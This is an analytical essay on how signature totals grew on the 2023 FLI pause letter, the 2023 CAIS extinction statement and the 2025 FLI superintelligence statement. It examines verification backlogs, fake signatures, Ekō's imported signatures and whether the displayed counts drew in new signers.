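# Signature totals on three AI risk open letters: how they grew and whether showing them drew in more signers

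## The three letters and what their totals were meant to show

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American non-profits published three statements on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and invited people to sign them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has worked on extreme risks from new technology since 2014, organised the first and third. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised the second. The number of signatories ranged from hundreds to more than a hundred thousand.

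The displayed total is the number shown at a given moment by the counter on FLI's web pages. It is hard to interpret because it may attract new signers or only record them. When it stops rising, the letter may have run out of supporters, or news coverage may have faded.

### What each letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that same month, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also covered other topics, including watermarking and public funding for safety research. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart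 Russell and the heads of several campaigning groups. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. After that, anyone could add their name through a form on the page. A year later, the letter had more than 30,000 signers, according to *The Pause Letter* by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024).

The exact publication date of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter is unclear. FLI's page is dated 22 March 2023, and Aguirre counted his anniversary from that day. But *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the date he signed, and FLI admitted that somebody had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo. FLI probably began gathering names around 22 March, and most of the public probably first saw the letter about a week later. Launch signatories,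 whose names the organisers collect before release, matter for any count because they are already in the total when the first outsider sees the page.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, along with the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement says that the world should count the danger of human extinction from AI among its priorities, together with dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It does not commit signers to a pause, a law or a deadline. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, reported that the release coincided with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss AI regulation.

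The CAIS statement's brevity was useful. One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that every extra claim gives someone the organisers want as a signer a reason to refuse. If there is a ceiling on signatures, it therefore depends on the wording. People who would never back a six-month halt could sign the CAIS statement without contradicting themselves, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign it.

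The CAIS page also has a sign-up form that anyone can fill in, but CAIS verifies signatures before publishing them. The page lists hundreds of people, nearly all under one of two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Most hold an academic post, an executive title or a research job, so the list looks far more like a roll of experts than a petition. Readers have to count the names to get a total, because the page doesn't show one.

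The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* brought back the signature counter and kept the text short. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement launched on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's website lists it under 22 September, perhaps because the institute dates its letters from an earlier, private stage. Anyone could sign, either on the statement's site or through the campaign group Ekō. On launch day, forum user plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that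 Ekō's signatures seemed to count towards the same total, and FLI's page now acknowledges that they do. In 2026, FLI displayed a total above 100,000.

### Why anyone counts

Famous signatories make it hard to claim that serious researchers do not worry about extinction. CAIS described Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists, and once both have signed, a ten-thousandth signature does nothing more to rebut that claim.

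The number of signatures is a response to a different complaint. After the 2025 launch, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that critics of AI safety had dismissed the idea of superintelligence as lacking mainstream scientific and public support. Hinton's signature can help show scientific support, but only a large number of signers can show public support. FLI had already emphasized both rank and numbers in 2023, when it reported that more than a thousand chief executives and more than a thousand professors had signed the pause letter, and said that the letter had given voice to a "huge undercurrent of concern".

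Totals also serve as advertising. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was posting the running figure on X on the day of the 2025 launch. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, sent soon afterwards, followed the number in its title with "Will you join us?" This appeal makes sense only if a large total gives people some reason to sign. FLI offered no evidence that readers respond this way, and it may never have checked, since campaigners quote big numbers out of habit. One reader of the CAIS newsletter wrote of being proud to be among the first thousand signers. That reader was evidently paying attention to the count, but had signed when it was still small.

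### Common knowledge, and how a count differs from a poll

CAIS gave a more precise reason for wanting numbers. Its preamble says that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement aims to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. FLI used almost the same words in 2025 about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. The pause letter, whose stated purpose was the pause, has no such sentence.

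"Common knowledge" here is a term from philosophy and game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from mutual knowledge, which only requires each member of a group to know a fact. For the fact to be common knowledge, each member must also know that everyone in the group knows it, know that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

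The encyclopedia's example is a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student has heard about it, but each may think she is the only one. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know too. They can therefore act together, for instance by all going for coffee without anyone worrying about being the only one absent. The Alignment Forum's *Common Knowledge*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, emphasizes that people can rely on a commonly known fact because they trust that everyone else is coordinating around it too.

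If half the staff in a university department worry about extinction from AI but each assumes the others would laugh, a published statement with colleagues' names on it could end their silence. Some readers thought the CAIS statement had done this immediately. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that 350 leading people had "come clean" at once and could no longer deny having said it, then added a note conceding that this might not be true or might not last. Another commenter was annoyed that new names were not appearing. He argued that for the statement to encourage people who had kept quiet, an academic needed to see who at her own institution had signed, since she was unlikely to end up collaborating with Hinton. A helper on the project replied that CAIS was publishing new names as it verified them. A total alone would not have met his objection, because a worried lecturer could learn from it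 that other people shared her concern, but not whether any of them were her colleagues.

A counter on a web page does not strictly produce common knowledge either. A visitor learns the total and can assume that other visitors see the same figure, but she doesn't know whether her head of department has ever opened the page. The Alignment Forum makes this distinction between common knowledge and merely public information, and adds that common knowledge is rather hard to establish. A headline comes closer, because a newspaper reader can usually assume that colleagues saw the story too. The press may therefore have done much of what CAIS and FLI hoped the growing number would do.

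Both organisations also cited opinion polls, which measure something different from signature totals. In 2023, CAIS pointed to a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. FLI released its own poll alongside the 2025 statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release, reports that 64 percent of Americans believed nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026.

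A poll privately questions a sample chosen to represent a population and estimates the share who hold a view, which can fall as well as rise. An open letter's total counts only people who chose to sign, so it doesn't measure a share of any population, and apart from occasional removals it can only go up. But signers have lent their support to a public appeal without being prompted by an interviewer, often under their own names. A poll can show that a majority agrees without identifying any of its members to the others.

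The poll result and the signature total can differ greatly without either being wrong. Sixty-four percent of American adults is well over a hundred million people, while the statement, which anyone in the world can sign, has signatures in the low hundred thousands. Most of those Americans have presumably never come across the form, and people who agree with a pollster won't necessarily sign.

### A rising total and a stalled one

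Social information is information about how many other people have already taken part in something. A displayed total is one example, and an email telling one person that 40,000 others have signed is another. The email creates no common knowledge, since its reader cannot tell who else received it, but it might still persuade her to sign. She might take the number as a sign that the cause is sound, that signing is safe, or that the campaign has a chance. So a displayed total could bring in signers even if it created no common knowledge.

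A total has reached a plateau when it hardly grows for some period, which anyone can check with a few dated observations. A ceiling is a limit on how many people are willing to sign. It is only one possible cause of a plateau, so a plateau alone does not show that a letter has reached its ceiling. The organisers may have stopped promoting the letter, or they may have a backlog of names to verify. The six months that the letter asked for may have run out, so that signing no longer seems to have a point. Or everyone who heard about the letter and liked it may have signed, while millions who would like it have not heard about it.

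FLI's newsletter appeal rests on the idea that some people will sign because they see that many others have, and that the larger total will then lead still more people to sign. Once the counter has stalled, a sceptic can claim instead that everyone willing to sign has done so, and that the final total shows roughly how much support there was.

These claims can both be true, since showing a total could draw in signers quickly until nobody willing was left. But they support conflicting interpretations of the total. If people's decisions to sign depend on how many others they can see have signed, a letter that starts slowly may stall while most of its potential supporters wait for a bigger crowd (threshold models formalise this). Its final total is then a poor measure of how many people agree with it. To read the plateau as a measure of support, the sceptic has to assume that people decide largely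 on the merits of the text, and that the letter has reached most of those who would sign.

Both sides may also be overestimating the counter's effect. The total might have little influence, and signatures might simply follow news coverage, with people signing when they read about a letter and stopping when the papers stop writing about it. All three statements came out to heavy publicity. Aguirre recalled headlines around the world for the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety listed the New York Times, CNN, Fox News and the BBC among the outlets that covered its statement, and FLI could name the Associated Press, the Guardian and the Washington Post for the 2025 statement. The early days of each letter are therefore poor evidence that the total drew in signers, because the coverage and the total were most conspicuous at the same time and a new signer could have been responding to either.

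## How a signature comes to be counted and displayed

The organisers of an open letter collect the first signatures privately, before release. Once the letter is public, a visitor fills in a web form and receives an email asking them to confirm their address. Software removes spam and duplicate entries, a staff member checks the rest, and the organisers publish the names. The displayed total goes up by one for each signature at some point in this process.

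The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that all published signatures go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by someone on its "data vetting team". It gives the same description beside the signatures to its 2015 letter on AI research priorities, so this seems to be its standing procedure. FLI calls a signature "verified" only if its staff have been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has declared publicly that they signed.

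That description doesn't specify when the counter goes up. It could rise when someone submits the form, confirms their address, or appears on the published list. On launch day, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised more than 15,000 signatures to its 2025 superintelligence statement. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 42 hours, which a handful of people could do in a day, and FLI already had some of the names before launch. So FLI may or may not have reviewed those signatures before counting them. In 2023, the number on the page seems to have followed the published names, because it stayed low while FLI was holding names back.

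### False names on the pause letter

The pause letter went online without most of these checks. Names sent through the form seem to have appeared on the list automatically, and FLI deleted the false ones as it noticed them.

Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted. Altman would have been calling for a halt to his own company's work. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared near the top, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule.

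Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports that the names of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, appeared among the signatures. Whoever entered Xi's name misspelt his country's name, an error that a human reviewer would probably have caught. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed.

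In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute blamed the fake signatures on the leak of the embargoed letter on social media, which let people add names "maliciously" before FLI was ready to publish widely. The leak could explain the first Altman entry, but not the second or Ja Rule's, which both appeared after the embargo ended. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* relayed the Guardian's explanation that FLI had not checked identities well enough beforehand. This fits the order of events better.

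FLI then stopped adding names to the visible list and put up a notice, which Gorrell copied, headed "Signatories list paused due to high demand". In it, FLI said that it was still collecting signatures but would not show new ones until its vetting had caught up, and that it had directly verified the signatures near the top. FLI repeated this assurance about the top names in the FAQ but did not extend it to the rest of the list.

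### How many names FLI was holding back

When Gorrell saw the notice, it stood above a list of just over 1,100 signatories. Fortune (2023) gave the same figure on 29 March. By 1 April, the list had about 1,800, according to the Guardian's account in Asia Business Daily. Judging from these figures alone, the letter gained about 700 signatures in three days, which would be a rather poor result given the worldwide publicity.

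But Vice reported that more than 30,000 people had signed. Its article says the letter was published "on Tuesday" and mentions a press conference "on Wednesday", so the reporter presumably wrote it that week. If the figure also dates from that week, FLI was displaying fewer than one in fifteen of the signatures it had received. Vice gives no source for the number, though, and may have updated the article later, once the list had caught up.

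A second hint comes from the FAQ that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 March. In it, FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signers. Together they would come to about 3,300 people, well above the 1,800 names on the list a day later. This evidence has the same weakness, since FLI kept revising the FAQ and could have added the figures afterwards. A large backlog is still the most natural explanation of both numbers. None of these accounts gives the date the hold ended.

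The hold matters for the claim that a visible total persuades people to sign, because visitors to the page during the busiest days of news coverage saw a list of between one and two thousand names. If tens of thousands of people signed in that period, the running total did not show them that tens of thousands of others had too, although they could see Elon Musk's name at the top of the list and had probably read about the letter in the news.

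### What a backlog does to a curve

An invented example shows how far a displayed total can differ from the number of people who have signed. Suppose 4,000 people sign a letter on its first day, 3,000 on the second, 2,000 on the third, 1,000 on the fourth, and 500 on each day after that. All the signatures are genuine. In one version, the organisers publish 1,000 names on the first day, then nothing until the end of the fifth day, when they release all the names they hold. In the other, they publish names every day, but their staff can check only 2,000 a day.

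| Day (invented figures) | New signatures | All signatures so far | Displayed total if organisers hold names until day 5 | Displayed total if staff check 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 10,500 | 10,500 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
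| 7 | 500 | 11,500 | 11,500 | 11,500 |

Interest in this letter is highest on the first day and then fades. Because of the hold, however, the displayed total stays flat for days and then jumps by 9,500 on the fifth day, when only 500 people signed. Someone looking for a cause in that day's news might well find an endorsement or a television appearance and wrongly credit it for the jump.

The steady version is harder to spot. Its total climbs by exactly 2,000 a day for five days because that is how fast the staff work, but the curve looks like constant enthusiasm among signers. By the sixth day all three running totals agree, so a reading taken then would be accurate in every version.

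Names can be checked before they are posted without a delay of days. One reader of the pause letter had helped run an earlier online petition, where he or a colleague read every name before posting it. They checked the queue every hour or two, so names appeared in small batches through the day. A chart of daily totals would not show batches like these. But this method only works if there are few enough signatures for two people to read.

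### The extinction statement's bar for publication

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its statement two months after the trouble with the pause letter, and it had built an email check before launch. CAIS said in its press release that it had verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. Anyone who submits the form now sees a notice that CAIS may verify their email address or contact them to confirm their identity.

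The helper who answered complaints on LessWrong about missing names said that signers had to confirm a work email address. Unlike a free webmail account, a work address ties a name to an institution. Some people missed the confirmation email, so CAIS made it more conspicuous and added a note to the form telling signers to expect it. Even after confirmation, the team couldn't always be sure that the address belonged to the person named, so some entries needed further checking. An email check therefore excludes some real supporters who never confirm, and a few possible impostors still pass it.

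CAIS also decided whether each signer was notable enough to be listed, a step that FLI's description of its checks does not mention. The helper wrote of a "bar for name publication" and promised that all "noteworthy" signatures would appear within days. The reasoning was that the statement would have more authority and be more useful for coordination if every name on it cleared the bar. This makes sense for a statement meant to show that experts are worried, but it also means that someone who wasn't considered notable could fill in the form, confirm an address and never appear on the list.

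The critic who had complained about the delay accepted that checking takes time, but thought CAIS should have recruited more people, perhaps volunteers, to handle a surge it could have expected. He pointed out that attention to the statement would drop fast. This is a good objection if the list was supposed to encourage others to sign, because a hesitant colleague who visited on the first day and didn't return couldn't be reassured by a name published on the fourth.

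The page seems to have lacked a running total from the start. On 31 May 2023, a day after release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page listed names and job titles directly under the heading "Signatories", and it did the same in January 2026. Counting those names gives the number of people CAIS has chosen to publish. That number stops growing if CAIS stops reviewing submissions, even if people are still filling in the form.

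### Ekō's 5,000 signatures

The Future of Life Institute displayed 71,390 signatures on the 2025 statement's website in July 2026 and noted that 5,000 of them (7 percent) came from "the same petition by Ekō". The institute's main site has shown a much higher figure.

The figure of 5,000 is suspiciously round, so FLI probably typed it in or rounded down a larger number instead of connecting its counter to Ekō's. If so, new signatures on Ekō's site did not change FLI's total until someone at FLI updated the figure by hand. Readings taken just before and just after such an update would differ by thousands, even though thousands of people had not signed in between.

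The two routes may also differ in how strictly they check signers. On launch day, plex, in the forum post about the Future of Life Institute statement, described Ekō's route as apparently "lower checking/privacy preserving". He phrased this as a question, and it is one user's impression of a web form, so it is weak evidence. Another user recommended FLI's own form to people who wanted their names to be public, which suggests that Ekō's signers could stay anonymous. If they did, they were counted in the total but not added to the list of names, so nobody outside the two organisations can check the total by counting the list.

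FLI doesn't explain beside the counter how Ekō verified its signers, or whether anyone removed people who had signed in both places. A filter could catch these duplicates only if Ekō shared email addresses or something equivalent, which might conflict with a promise of privacy. Any double counting would make little difference, since the total would still be 66,390 even if all 5,000 Ekō signers had also signed on FLI's site.

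### The hidden count of the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and a coalition of unions, faith groups and campaigners released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles, one of which repeats the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Beneath each of its letters, FLI prints a short list of its others, normally with a signature count beside each title. The Declaration's entry has the word "Hidden" instead of a count.

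FLI gives no reason for this next to the label. There is also no explanation on the Declaration's website or in Hardin's (2026) launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, which names some of the endorsers and adds "over 100 others".

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, the page that collects its letters, displays 276 signatures for one letter on autonomous weapons and only 110 for another. That makes it less likely that FLI hid the Declaration's count to avoid showing a small number next to the superintelligence statement's 134,015. Several older letters have the label "Closed" instead of a number, which presumably means that nobody can sign them any more. "Hidden" must mean something else, since people could still endorse the Declaration.

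The count is already public on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which lists four names "and 904 more", along with 313 organisations. The organisers invited only organisations and prominent individuals to endorse it, and they ask for an institutional email address. Perhaps FLI thought it would mislead readers to show this number beside totals from letters that anyone could sign. That would be a sensible reason, but FLI hasn't stated it, and the label could just as easily be a website setting that nobody thought about.

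### What a displayed total measures

A displayed total is the number of entries that have passed the organisers' checks by a given moment, plus any they have brought in from elsewhere. It is close to the number of people who signed, but not identical. The list of endorsers on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains duplicates, even though it is short and has stricter entry rules. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology appears twice with the same job title. The Transparency Coalition and The Human Line Project each appear twice among the organisations, perhaps because two members of staff filled in the form, and one "organisation" is listed as "Self". Anybody can find these errors in a list of 900 in a few minutes, but hardly anyone would read through 100,000 names to look for them.

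The number of false signatures is harder to judge. The known fakes on the pause letter all used the names of famous people, because famous people get asked about their signatures. LeCun could deny his to a large audience on Twitter, but nobody would deny the signature of an invented person. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) provides an email address for reporting signatures added in error, which helps only people who discover that they are on the list. We therefore can't tell from the five or six exposed fakes whether the letter had ten false entries or a thousand. Email confirmation makes a large number of fakes less likely among the signatures that FLI collected after it changed its procedure.

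Totals from different letters can't be compared directly because the requirements for signing differed. The pause letter required an email address, the one-sentence extinction statement required signers to be notable, and people who signed through Ekō may have faced fewer checks than either group. The pause letter's tens of thousands of names, compared with hundreds on the extinction statement, therefore don't show that the pause was a hundred times more popular.

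Changes in a total need even more careful interpretation than the total itself. The difference between two readings is the number of signatures the organisers released or imported between them, minus the number they removed. Removals are presumably why the pause letter's total later fell slightly. In a letter's first weeks, a change over a few days may reflect little more than how many people FLI had working through the queue. Over several months the queue has time to clear, so a total that barely moves for a year is good evidence that few people are signing.

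## Growth of the two 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) pause letter probably became public at midnight New York time on 29 March 2023 (the evening of 28 March in California). *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) appeared in TIME one minute later, which suggests that a press embargo had just ended. FLI's own page dates the letter 22 March, but a growth curve starting then would show it gaining about 160 names a day during a week when hardly anyone outside FLI's circle could have seen it.

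### The pause letter's first three days

By the morning of 29 March, the list already had about 1,100 names. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that figure at 6:34 am New York time, and Semafor gave the same figure for that morning. Gairola (2023), in *Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Pinterest Founder Sign Open Letter To Pause Trials*, gave an exact count of 1,125 in an article that a brokerage's website posted at 10:00 am. Most of these people must have been launch signatories, since the public had only a few overnight hours to sign.

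Other press figures from the launch are much less precise. Gizmodo reported more than 500 signers, and Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, reported more than 1,000. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* gives 1,000 in its headline, 1,100 in the line below and 1,125 in the last paragraphs, all for the same reading of the total. Old figures also stayed in use for months. Fortune (2023) still reported in July that 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers had signed, when the displayed total was probably more than ten times as high.

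A figure such as "more than 1,100" is only a minimum, so subtracting one such figure from another can give a badly wrong growth rate. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reported more than 1,200 signers at 6:45 am on 30 March, a day after Kahn reported "over 1,100". If both writers rounded down to the nearest hundred, the letter gained between 1 and 199 signers. Starting from the exact count of 1,125 narrows the range to between 75 and 174.

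The displayed total then rose faster, and in two days the daily gain went from around 100 to more than 400. An undated notice from the engineering institution IET gives over 1,300 signatories, and the debate website ProCon gives 1,380 signatures by 30 March. On Friday 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number above 1,800.

That was probably because FLI's staff were getting through their queue faster, not because the letter was gathering momentum. Detlaf, in *Elon Musk & Signatories Call for a Pause in AI Development*, had already seen FLI's notice about the backlog on the day of release. The readings also show that FLI's "pause" of the visible list was incomplete, with a few hundred names still added each day.

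Far more people apparently filled in the form. In a newsletter dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited readers to join "over 30,000" people who had signed. Reuters' figure for the same day is about 6 percent of that. The two figures are consistent if Reuters took its number from the page and FLI counted every submission it had received.

However, FLI might have edited the newsletter later, and the newsletter dates on its website are unreliable. The website also gives 31 March for the following issue, *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), which mentions a policy brief that is apparently the one FLI published on 12 April. But the earlier newsletter mentions nothing that clearly happened after March, and Vice's article from the same week also gave the figure of 30,000. So the letter most likely received 30,000 submissions in three days, or about 10,000 a day.

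### From 12,000 to 33,705

The Brussels Times' *More than 12,000 signatories call for slowing down the development of AI* reports that FLI had received about 50,000 signatures but had authenticated only about a quarter of them. The article is undated, but it probably appeared in April 2023, because it treats the letter as news and says that GPT-4 came out "in mid-March" without giving a year. It is the best evidence that the displayed total lagged far behind the number of signatures received.

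The next count came about five months later, on 21 September, when the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) said that more than 30,000 people had signed. FLI must have meant signatures that had passed its checks, because it had been quoting a larger number in spring. Aguirre repeated "more than 30,000" on 22 March 2024.

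Exact totals are available only for 2026. On 23 February, the Future of Life Institute page showed 33,705 signatures, according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference website unconnected with the letter. By 3 August, the institute was displaying 31,810.

The table lists the main readings in order. All times are those printed with the articles, and the ranges in the last column allow for rounding and for readings without an exact time.

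| Date | Source | Figure | Average displayed gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023, 6:34 am | Kahn | over 1,100 | (start) |
| 29 March, 10:00 am | Gairola | 1,125 | too soon to calculate |
| 30 March, 6:45 am | Mathews | more than 1,200 | 90 to 200 |
| 30 March, time unknown | ProCon | 1,380 | 160 to 300, counted from 1,125 |
| 31 March | Reuters | more than 1,800 | roughly 400 to 500 |
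| 31 March, if the page date is right | Future of Life Institute | over 30,000, probably received | not a displayed total |
| probably April 2023 | The Brussels Times | more than 12,000 authenticated, about 50,000 received | unknown |
| 21 September 2023 | Future of Life Institute | more than 30,000 | about 160, counted from 31 March |
| 22 March 2024 | Aguirre | more than 30,000 | unknown |
| 23 February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 33,705 | at most about 4, counted from September 2023 |
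| 3 August 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | fell by 1,895 in all |

The average of 160 a day between March and September 2023 is the least informative number here. It would be the same whether FLI worked through the whole backlog in April and added almost nobody after that, or published names slowly all summer.

The slow growth after September 2023 is much better established, even though the starting figure is rounded. If "more than 30,000" meant 30,001, the letter gained about 3,700 signatures over the next 29 months, or about four a day. If it meant 33,000, the letter gained less than one a day. Either way, growth levelled off sometime between April and September 2023.

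### How much of the total came early

The letter's displayed total grew very slowly at first. About a day after release, the page showed some 1,200 names, or 3.6 percent of the February 2026 total (3.8 percent of the lower August total). About 1,100 of those names were already there on the first morning. The first full day added about 100 more, or 0.3 percent of all signatures that came after the initial 1,100.

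Nobody seems to have recorded the displayed total exactly one week after release. It was at least 1,800, or 5 percent of the February 2026 figure, because it had reached that level on the third day. If The Brussels Times published its article by 5 April, the share after a week was at least 36 percent. The share after a month is also uncertain. It was at least 36 percent if the article came out in April, and it could have been close to 100 percent.

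The number of signatures received followed nearly the opposite pattern. If the newsletter's date is right, more than 30,000 of the 50,000 signatures known to have reached FLI by spring, or about 60 percent, arrived within three days. That share would be lower if many more people signed later. Even then, the letter received signatures fastest while its displayed total was rising by only a few hundred a day.

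The highest displayed total on record is 33,705, so at least 16,000 of the 50,000 submissions FLI received were never added to it, and more if some of the 33,705 signed after spring. Some of the missing entries will be spam, duplicates and false names. Others probably came from real people who never confirmed their email address. The plateau therefore undercounts the people who tried to sign, although nobody outside FLI can say by how much.

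### The fall in 2026

The pause letter's displayed total dropped 5.6 percent, from 33,705 on 23 February 2026 to 31,810 in copies of the page from that spring and summer. The drop erased at least half of the letter's gain since September 2023.

The higher figure, 33,705, comes only from Longterm Wiki's stored copy of FLI's page. Longterm Wiki's own summary also gives "over 33,000 signatures", but that number was probably taken from the same page, so it adds little support. There is no obvious reason to doubt the figure, since the copy has the same heading, publication date and opening paragraphs as FLI's page, and 33,705 is consistent with FLI's repeated "more than 30,000".

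FLI doesn't explain the fall on the letter's page. Several things could have caused it:

- Signers may have asked FLI to take their names off.
- FLI may have run its spam and duplicate filters again over old entries, or a member of staff may have reviewed names that had slipped through in 2023.
- FLI may have deleted old personal data for legal or privacy reasons.
- A change to the website may have altered which entries the counter includes, for example by leaving out signatures that lack a confirmed email address.

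Weekly copies from March 2026 would help distinguish these explanations. Requests from individual signers would probably lower the total gradually, whereas a clean-up or a change to the website would remove most of the 1,895 at once. Even a sudden drop would not show whether the deleted entries had belonged to real people, so the fall does not establish that 1,895 supporters changed their minds.

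The plateau could mean that people stopped signing, or that the organisers deleted old signatures as fast as new ones arrived. FLI has not published a separate figure for removals.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 names. The Los Angeles Times (2023) described the signatories that day as "hundreds" of business leaders and academics. CAIS lists its signatories without numbering them, so no later dated total is on record.

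The list grew after launch as CAIS verified more names. In January 2026 the page still listed only hundreds of people. If that means fewer than 1,000, the list had gained at most 650 names in over two and a half years, or less than one a day. Most of that growth may have come in the first week, but a launch figure and an upper limit are not enough to show this.

On these numbers, CAIS had at least 35 percent of its eventual list on the first morning, while the pause letter had about 3 percent of its February 2026 total. CAIS collected the signatories it most wanted before release, then added only newcomers who met its standard for notability. Much of its list would therefore be in place at launch however many people filled in the form afterwards, so the difference doesn't mean that interest in the statement faded faster.

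Anybody with an email address could sign the pause letter, so billions of people were eligible, and the total depended on how many of them heard about it and cared enough to sign. The extinction statement could draw only on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people whom CAIS might consider notable. If CAIS had accepted only full professors and chief executives, its list would have been shorter even if everyone's opinions were the same.

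The two letters also asked for different things. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 May that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter were on the new list. Altman was at the top, though he had criticised the earlier letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". His signature would count as one in either total, but it mattered far more to CAIS than one more name did to a letter with tens of thousands.

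A fairer comparison would count the same kind of person on both lists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed in its FAQ that over 1,500 professors had signed the pause letter, and someone could count the professors on CAIS's page. But FLI included professors of any subject, so the count would have to be limited to AI researchers. The result would still depend on whom each organisation had approached before launch.

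### Did growth follow the news?

The pause letter had its heaviest coverage in its first week. FLI's newsletter listed the Financial Times, Wired, The New York Times and a dozen others. In the same days, according to the FAQ, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics. Some of the coverage was hostile, including a Reuters article of 31 March about four AI experts who objected to the letter's use of their work.

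In April, according to Jones, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the letter by calling for rules on foundation models (large AI models that companies adapt to many uses), and witnesses discussed the letter at a US Senate hearing on defence. There was more news about AI risk in May, but less of it was about the letter. *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (Jones, 2023) covers warnings from Hinton and Bengio, a Senate hearing at which Altman testified, progress on the European Union's AI law and, at the end of the month, CAIS's statement.

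| Period in 2023 | Main news | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 March | worldwide reports on the letter; four cited experts object | displayed total goes from about 1,100 to over 1,800; FLI has probably received over 30,000 | not yet public |
| April | European lawmakers and a Senate hearing take up the letter | over 12,000 displayed and about 50,000 received, if the undated reading belongs here | not yet public |
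| May | Hinton and Bengio speak out; Altman testifies; CAIS releases its statement | no reading | more than 350 names on 30 May |
| September | the letter's six months run out | more than 30,000 | no total |

The displayed total did not follow the news, since most of its growth came after the first week of April, or at least after the first three days, when the biggest headlines were over. The number of signatures received fits the coverage much better, because well over half of the known submissions probably arrived while many newspapers were writing about the letter. Two or three readings are too few to show more than that. Even without the press, FLI's email to its 25,000 subscribers and signers passing the link to friends would produce an early rush after a letter's release.

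A second wave of signatures in May 2023 would have shown that general news about AI risk was enough to draw signers, because the news was full of the subject while FLI's letter was two months old and FLI had no new release to promote. The size of any such wave is uncertain because there is no reading of the total between spring and September. At most about 21,700 people could have been added after the total passed 12,000 (33,705 minus 12,000), and all of them could have come from FLI's backlog of 38,000 unchecked signatures.

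The first global AI safety summit, an American executive order on AI and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act, all of which Aguirre described in his anniversary article, came after September 2023. The pause letter still gained no more than about four signatures a day after that month. General news about AI was evidently not enough to restart growth.

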